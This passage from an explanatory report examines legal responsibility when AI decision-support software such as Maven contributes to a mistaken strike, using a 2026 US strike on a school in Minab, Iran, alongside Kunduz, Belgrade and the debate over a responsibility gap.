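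China has called for human control of weapons in papers to UN bodies since 2021. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. One condition is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. In November 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China does not seem to have published the rules its own staffs follow when software recommends a conventional target.

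### Which texts bind anyone

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has dealt with decision support most directly. It accepts that such software may help commanders to comply with the law, for example by bringing together more information about civilians. Its recommendations, which do not bind states, are that people continue to make the legal judgements, that armed forces test the software and train its users to recognise its limits, and that commanders use the time the software saves to verify targets.

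In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views. A second resolution, a year later, called for informal talks in Geneva in 2026. Both resolutions are nonbinding. In separate UN talks, governments are discussing a possible treaty on autonomous weapons, which would not cover most decision support.

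Governments have also met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a call to action, while Israel attended but did not sign. China declined to endorse the more detailed text agreed in Seoul in 2024. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, but the United States and China did not. Support from the two largest military powers fell as the texts became more specific, though the change of government in Washington may explain the American refusal.

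| Text | Covers decision support? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Mostly not | The US Defense Department, which can rewrite it |
| JSP 936 | Yes | British defence staff |
| NATO's principles | Yes | Nobody in law; members made a political promise |
| ICRC recommendations | Yes | Nobody |
| General Assembly resolutions | Yes | Nobody |
| REAIM declarations | Yes | Nobody in law |
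| Law of war treaties | Yes, because they cover every attack | States that have joined them |

Only the treaties bind states under international law. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 places its duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Its drafters assumed that people would decide and did not specify how much of the thinking a machine could do for them.

### What would make the decision more than a signature

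Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that humans will always make the final decision would hold even if those decisions were very poor. Suppose software recommends targeting the barracks of the bridging company at the river. A duty officer sees a name, a set of coordinates, an estimate of one civilian death and a button marked "approve". He has a minute before the next target appears. If he presses the button, a human has made the final decision, even though he doesn't know that the barracks entry is four months old.

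A useful rule would have to set a minimum review time for each target, so that a commander with too few reviewers had to find more or strike fewer targets. It would have to count only the time spent on one folder at a time, or a reviewer could open ten at once and count the same minutes toward each. It would also need an exception for crews under missile attack. Directive 3000.09 has a suitable model for this exception, because its exemption for urgent defence applies only to weapons that fire at equipment.

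The rule would also have to list what the officer must see. For a building, the list might include the newest image and its date, when anyone last checked who used the building, the original sources behind the label and any unresolved objection. The list should also state what the software did not check, which some of Maven's users at Central Command apparently misunderstood. It should be short, since an officer who receives 40 fields will probably read only a few.

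Authority to refuse is harder to write into a rule, because a junior analyst with a veto over attacks would be taking over the commander's job. But the rule could let an analyst put a hold on the label, which would keep the target off the strike list until the J-2 settled the question or the commander overrode the hold in writing. The commander would still decide whether to attack, but would know about the doubt. The intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target in 1999 could not place such a hold. If analysts held 20 of 1,000 targets and each took two hours to resolve, the work would occupy four people for a ten-hour shift.

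The rule should also make refusal the default, so that a target nobody reviews in time drops off the list. Officers who refuse need protection too, because a right to refuse is of little use to someone who expects to lose a promotion over it.

Inspectors could then check whether officers ever use their right to refuse a target. Suppose 2 per cent of the targets that reach an officer are wrong and he catches half of them. He should refuse about one target in 100. The chance that he would approve 600 in a row is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 1 in 400, so such a run would suggest that either the targets were much better than assumed or he was not really checking. A quota of refusals would be a mistake, because a busy officer could meet it by rejecting targets at random. Inspectors would learn more by reading the folders he approved and asking him what he had seen in them.

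## Who answers when a strike goes wrong

Suppose a missile hits the bridging company's old barracks and kills displaced families who had moved in. The duty officer had one minute to look at the target and pressed "approve". Investigators must then work out who had a duty to find out about the families, and whether failing to do so was a breach of the law of war, a crime or a matter for military discipline. Each has its own test, and the same failure can meet one without meeting the others.

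### The duty to verify

Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, the people who plan an attack or decide on it must take every "feasible" step to check that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit the harm to civilians, and take constant care throughout the operation. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the duty of precaution as customary law, which binds states without a treaty, according to Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*

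"Feasible" means practically possible with the time, information and equipment available. A new picture of the barracks is feasible if a drone is free and the strike can wait an hour. Commanders who attack from a distance have to depend on their intelligence staff, but Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that they must still assess how reliable the information is. It cites a report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, prepared for the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which called for commanders to set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets.

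Senior officers can feasibly do more. The head of a major command can order new images of every target on a list of 1,000, which a lieutenant cannot do. Kumar therefore thinks the duty can reach the highest levels of command and can arise long before anyone proposes a particular attack.

Governments disagree about how strict the duty is. Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, France and the Netherlands read it as requiring accurate intelligence about protected places and civilians' daily movements before an attack. The Pentagon's law of war manual calls for a good-faith decision based on the information available at the time, and does not treat poor military judgement alone as a breach.

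The duty plainly covers the commander who approves the strike and the targeteers who prepare it. On a natural reading, it also covers an analyst who builds a target folder, since that is part of planning an attack. Switzerland, however, joined the protocol with a reservation that limited this part of Article 57 to officers commanding a battalion or more, and withdrew the reservation only in 2005. The duty is harder to apply to an analyst who updates a database with no attack in view. Just Security includes legal advisers because they take part in planning, though the commander can overrule their advice.

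A software supplier does not normally plan strikes or decide on them. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Palantir employees with high-level security clearances work at Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the company's software running. An employee who only restarts a server has no part in an attack, but one who chose the data sources or the alert threshold for a particular operation would come much closer to planning it. Whatever the employee's role, the state is responsible for what its armed forces do.

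### Doubt and the presumption of civilian status

Under the protocol, a house or school is presumed to be civilian in cases of doubt. This presumption applies to the same people as the duty to verify, but it helps only if somebody has a doubt and passes it on. The duty officer who reads "barracks, bridging company" has no doubt to resolve, and an analyst who wondered about washing lines in a photograph may not have mentioned them in the folder.

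The American version of the presumption, in the Pentagon's manual, has a further weakness. It no longer applies if the available information indicates that the target is military. An old database entry is available information, so the label that caused the mistake could also be used to rebut the presumption. The duty to verify mostly solves this problem, because a planner who has only an old label and could easily get a new picture has not done everything feasible.

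### What a reasonable commander would have known

Investigators know the outcome of a strike, which the commander did not know when ordering it. In 1948 an American tribunal in Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose troops had devastated the far north of Norway as they retreated. He had wrongly expected Soviet forces to pursue him. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on the devastation charge, because it judged his decision by the situation as it had appeared to him at the time.

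This rule protects a commander who makes an honest mistake, but it should not protect one who avoids asking questions. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Bill Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, writes that investigators must judge the planners on the information they had, but that attackers are also responsible for obtaining as much relevant information as possible beforehand. He notes that the long military build-up gave planners every opportunity to choose the first day's targets with care.

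A reasonable officer at the river would therefore have asked when anyone last checked who was living in the barracks. What counts as reasonable depends on the person's job. Nobody would blame a linguist for missing a wall in a satellite image, but an imagery analyst might have to explain missing it, and a legal adviser might have to explain not asking when the image was taken. The standard covers people who take part in attacks, so it does not apply to the supplier.

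It is disputed whether a state can be in breach when everyone acted reasonably. On Just Security's reading, the target must actually be military, whatever the attackers believed. The United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief is enough. On either view, a sincere but negligent belief does not make a strike lawful, though it may reduce an individual's guilt.

### When a mistake becomes a war crime

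Three officers could approve the attack on the barracks with different states of mind. The first never thinks about the age of the entry and is negligent. The second notices that it is four months old, realises that families may have moved in, and approves the strike anyway to save ten minutes. He is reckless because he knowingly takes a serious risk without good reason. The third knows about the families and wants to kill them. Any court would treat the third officer's act as a war crime, and hardly any lawyer would say the same of the first officer's. The legal argument about Minab is mostly about whether anyone there acted like the second officer, and whether that would be enough for a war crime.

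Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the crime of attacking civilian objects requires an intentional attack. Just Security concludes that a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of that standard if nobody in the chain knew about the school.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard of intent in its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, holding that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so wilfully. The Red Cross study of customary law also counts recklessness. But in American military law, Kumar explains, "willfully" generally means deliberately. The Uniform Code of Military Justice lists no separate war crimes, so prosecutors have to charge a soldier with an ordinary offence such as murder. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer who usually doubts that mistaken strikes are unlawful,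 says those offences are ill-suited to targeting errors.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a failure to take precautions can itself be a war crime. Kumar thinks such a failure is not automatically a war crime. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School*, by two specialists in military investigations, treats it as one if it is deliberate or reckless. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, takes a position between them. In the institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), she argues that a court may infer intent or recklessness from a gross failure to verify.

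War crimes law can apply to anyone with the required state of mind, including an analyst who knowingly files a false label or a supplier's employee who knowingly helps with an unlawful attack. In a large headquarters, the relevant knowledge is usually divided among several people. If one analyst knows about a new wall and someone else knows about the planned attack, a court cannot combine their knowledge to find that one person had the required state of mind. The state itself owes full reparation for a breach, which can include compensation and rehabilitation for survivors.

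### Command responsibility and dereliction of duty

Command responsibility makes a commander liable for subordinates' crimes that he failed to prevent or punish. Just Security describes the knowledge test as actual knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information. The Rome Statute uses that test for civilian superiors, such as a defence secretary. For military commanders, the statute's test is whether they knew or should have known about the crimes.

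The lower standard still may not help a prosecutor, because command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If every analyst, targeteer and lawyer was merely negligent, none of them committed a war crime, and the commander is not liable under this doctrine however careless he was. The doctrine works best when soldiers murder prisoners and their general ignores it, and does not fit a strike that went wrong because twenty people in a headquarters each trusted the one before.

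Dereliction of duty fits much better because a prosecutor does not have to prove an intention to hit civilians. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code, the prosecutor must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, wilfully or through neglect. A targeteer whose orders required him to check the date of the newest image could face a court-martial for skipping the check.

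The offence, as Just Security describes it, applies only to uniformed personnel, which would leave out civilian analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Someone must also have assigned the duty. If the analyst who noticed changes at Minab in 2019 had no order to correct the main database, it would be hard to say which duty that person neglected. Military law also generally sets a five-year limit for bringing charges, so a case about the 2019 note would probably be too late.

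| Rule | Analyst | Commander | Legal adviser | Software supplier | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify | Yes, when preparing an attack | Yes | Probably, as part of the planning staff | Normally no | Yes |
| Presumption of civilian status | Yes, when preparing an attack | Yes | Probably | Normally no | Yes |
| What a reasonable person would have known | Judged by the analyst's job | Judged by rank and resources | Judged by the adviser's job | No | Disputed |
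| War crime | Only with a guilty mind | Only with a guilty mind | Only with a guilty mind | Only employees who knowingly help | Owes reparation |
| Command responsibility | No | Yes, if a subordinate commits a crime | No | No | No |
| Dereliction of duty | If in uniform | Yes | If in uniform | No | No |

Victims have little chance of winning a suit against a supplier in American courts. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued both the government and companies that had helped to build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, largely because American law bars suits over the armed forces' combat activities in wartime. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, and $61.8 million of the settlement was for the families. The realistic sanction for a supplier is commercial, since the Pentagon can demand changes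 or buy from another company.

### Competing judgements on Minab

The school's separation from the naval base, the outdated label and the missing checks suggest a breach of the duty to verify. More than 100 American specialists in international law said in April that the strike likely violated the law of war, and could be a war crime if evidence showed recklessness. They made the war crime claim conditional because satellite pictures cannot show what planners were thinking.

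According to Amnesty International's *USA/Iran*, if the attackers did not realise that the building was a school, the strike was grossly negligent and a serious violation. If they knew that a school stood beside the compound and still attacked without taking precautions such as striking at night, Amnesty considers the attack reckless and says investigators should treat it as a possible war crime.

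In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The guided missile hit the building it was aimed at, but an attack is also indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, and the mission concluded that the Americans had not confirmed that the building was one. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports the mission's view that the failure to update the records and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission thought the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

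The UN experts based their report on interviews with 73 people, satellite images, photographs, videos and expert advice. They ruled out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the base next door, and concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

| Source | Breach of the law of war? | War crime? |
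|---|---|---|
| Just Security, on failed intelligence | Yes, of the duty to verify | Unlikely on the known facts, but dereliction is possible |
| Boothby | Apparently | Only if the attack was intentionally aimed at civilians or civilian objects |
| Kumar | Likely | Possibly, if individuals were reckless enough |
| Asser Institute | Yes, if the early findings are right | It would be difficult to deny intent or recklessness |
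| Amnesty International | Yes | Investigate as one if attackers knew about the school |
| UN mission | Yes | Reasonable grounds to believe so |
| US government | Inquiry findings unpublished | Rejects the UN finding |

The UN mission's hardest task was to show awareness of the risk. Murals, signs and a playground prove that planners could have discovered the school, but not that anyone recognised the risk and carried on. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is also lower than a criminal court would need to convict. Bo's argument also has difficulty establishing awareness, because people who never looked can make a very obvious mistake.

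The best evidence of awareness would be the alerts about outdated intelligence that, according to CNN, senior commanders ignored. If an alert named Minab, a commander who approved the strike without a new check would closely resemble the second officer at the barracks. If the alerts only described the target list in general, the case would be less clear.

The invented list of 1,000 targets with 34 wrong records shows why. A commander who knows the error rate can be virtually certain that the list contains a wrong record, yet the risk for any single target is only 3.4 per cent. A court would normally look at the specific attack that killed the victims, and a defence lawyer would argue that 3.4 per cent is not a substantial risk. A prosecutor could answer that the reason for taking a risk matters as well as its size. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would take under 170 hours for the whole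 list. Skipping that review before a planned opening strike, after a specific warning about old data, would be hard to justify.

The later missiles raise the separate question of whether a commander could have stopped them. Just Security describes three missiles hitting the compound in rapid succession, with the second striking a room where the principal had gathered pupils after the first. A photograph caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* puts two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. If the interval was that long and anyone was watching the site, a commander might have had time to call off the later strike. If planners had programmed every missile in advance and nobody was watching, nobody made a new decision between strikes, though investigators could still ask why nobody had arranged to watch.

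The US government has responded to the UN mission mainly by attacking its parent body, the Human Rights Council. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and that the United States had left the council over anti-American and antisemitic rhetoric, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A White House spokesperson called Iran's government the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes. The UN report also accuses Iran of crimes against humanity, which weakens the charge that the mission favours Tehran. Hegseth said American forces never target civilians, which denies an intentional attack but does not address negligence or recklessness.

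A better argument for the American side is that Iran may have broken the law too. The protocol requires a state to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations, and Boothby calls the school's location, so close to a military compound, a clear breach. An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that the school served the children of the Guard Corps's navy. Those children were still civilians. Iran's decision may explain why the school was in danger, but one side's breach does not release the other from its duty to verify its targets.

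No court is likely to settle the question soon. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's authority over crimes on its territory, but that would expose its own officials to prosecution too. Other countries' courts could use the UN findings in a criminal case if their laws allowed it and they could get custody of a suspect.

Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the law of war is not suited to giving the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians. This is true in the first weeks, when nobody outside the headquarters knows what the planners knew. Nine months later, much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the government's decision not to publish its inquiry.

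### What happened after Kunduz

The American gunship attack on the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz in October 2015 shows how the armed forces have handled a similar case. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, described the early findings that November. The gunship had taken off early, and its crew had neither a full briefing nor the list of protected sites. The coordinates for their target, a building the Taliban had seized, led them to an open field. They picked a large building nearby that seemed to match their description of the target.

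A minute before firing, the crew sent their headquarters the building's coordinates, which matched the hospital's. The headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. After hospital staff telephoned to say they were under attack, commanders took 17 minutes to understand what was happening. Campbell said the firing lasted 29 minutes, about half as long as Doctors Without Borders reported.

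In April 2016 General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, released the findings on the hospital strike. Investigators blamed human errors, poor procedures and failed equipment. They concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but that nobody had committed a war crime, because nobody had known the building was a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative or disciplinary penalties such as suspension and letters of reprimand, but none faced a court-martial.

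The military justified this by saying that the term "war crimes" usually applies only to intentional acts. Under the Yugoslav tribunal's approach, investigators would also have had to ask whether anyone had recognised a serious risk and ignored it. That was a reasonable question, because the crew were unsure which building they were looking at. The government also paid the victims' families and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. Kumar notes that such payments are not an admission of wrongdoing and fall short of the reparation international law requires.

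The aftermath of Minab has been much less open than that of Kunduz. Barack Obama phoned Doctors Without Borders to apologise within days of the Kunduz attack, and the military published its findings in under seven months. Trump, who had at first suggested that Iran was to blame, told Fox News on 14 July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

Like the Kunduz inquiry, the Minab inquiry is an administrative investigation. It can recommend discipline, but officers should refer any sign of a war crime to criminal investigators at once. Specialists who reviewed more than 200 such inquiries, and wrote Just Security's guide to them, found that investigators often lacked training, relied mainly on the military's own records, and rarely spoke to survivors. An inquiry that relies on targeting records could easily repeat the mistake it is investigating.

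Discipline has been rare and uneven. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Nobody lost their post over the 2021 Kabul strike. Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) warns that the Minab inquiry may also end without individual penalties.

### Does software leave a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think learning machines can cause harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for. Andreas Matthias made this argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally blame a machine's maker or user because that person can predict and control what it does. If a machine learns from experience and changes its own behaviour, the maker and user may both lack that control, so blaming them would be unjust.

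In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not foresee what it would learn, and the commanding officer did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death.

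Maven is a poor match for Sparrow's example, because an officer approves each target and can refuse. His argument applies only if the approval is a formality, as it nearly was for the duty officer who had one minute to decide on the barracks. Even then, the person who chose to allow only one minute planned the attack in the sense of Article 57 and can be questioned.

In an article for Völkerrechtsblog, the doctoral researcher Natali Gbele argues that when software helps to select targets, the legal duty to verify them extends to the software's reliability. Having a person make the final decision is not enough if opaque or poorly tested programs have shaped what that person sees. By this argument, a commander who used the detector from the earlier example would have to know that only 15 per cent of its alerts were right, and arrange checks accordingly. A commander who never asked how accurate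 it was would be in breach of that duty, even if nobody could explain why the software had flagged a particular lorry.

Bo reaches a similar conclusion from how such platforms work. Planners choose which data to load and can have the software flag old information, she writes, so failing to set it up properly would itself breach the duty of precaution. It is unclear whether Maven could flag old data before the strike. Some staff at Central Command expected it to, and Palantir added checks on the underlying intelligence afterwards. Somebody should have used the function if it existed or told the staff if it did not.

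This reply closes much of the gap in duties, but it is a scholarly argument, and no court seems to have ruled on it. It also leaves the gap in punishment open, because a commander who breaches the duty to verify by failing to test software has not necessarily committed a crime. The UN mission would have the same difficulty proving awareness.

A strike can also go wrong without anyone being at fault. Suppose the staff tested the software on recent footage of the area, a second sensor gave the same result, an analyst checked a picture taken that morning, and the software's label was still wrong. Blaming the commander would be unfair, but the same could happen with a careful analyst working without software. The law already accepts that some mistakes are blameless, and the state can still compensate the victims.

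Bo warns that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how an opaque system reached its recommendation, so a culpable person could escape responsibility because nobody can prove what the screen showed. A force can address this problem by logging the data, the software version, the score, the user's actions and the time spent on each target.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that after an accident involving an automated system, blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control, rather than on the system or its designers. She compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

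The Belgrade penalties fit her warning fairly well, since the officer who lost his job was mid-ranking. Kunduz fits it less well, because a general was among those disciplined. Völkerrechtsblog quotes an internal American description of the Minab strike as a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". That may be accurate, but "human error" makes it easy to look only for the analyst who wrote the note in the wrong system or the officer who created the coordinates. Other people ordered an opening attack on more than 1,000 targets, cut the civilian harm team from ten to one, and left the database unrepaired.

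Investigators at the barracks could avoid the same mistake by starting with the one minute the duty officer had to approve the target. They would ask who set that limit, who knew that the entry was four months old, and who could have sent a drone. The officer may still deserve a reprimand for approving a target he had not understood, but if a general had ordered 600 approvals in a ten-hour shift, the general would have more to explain.
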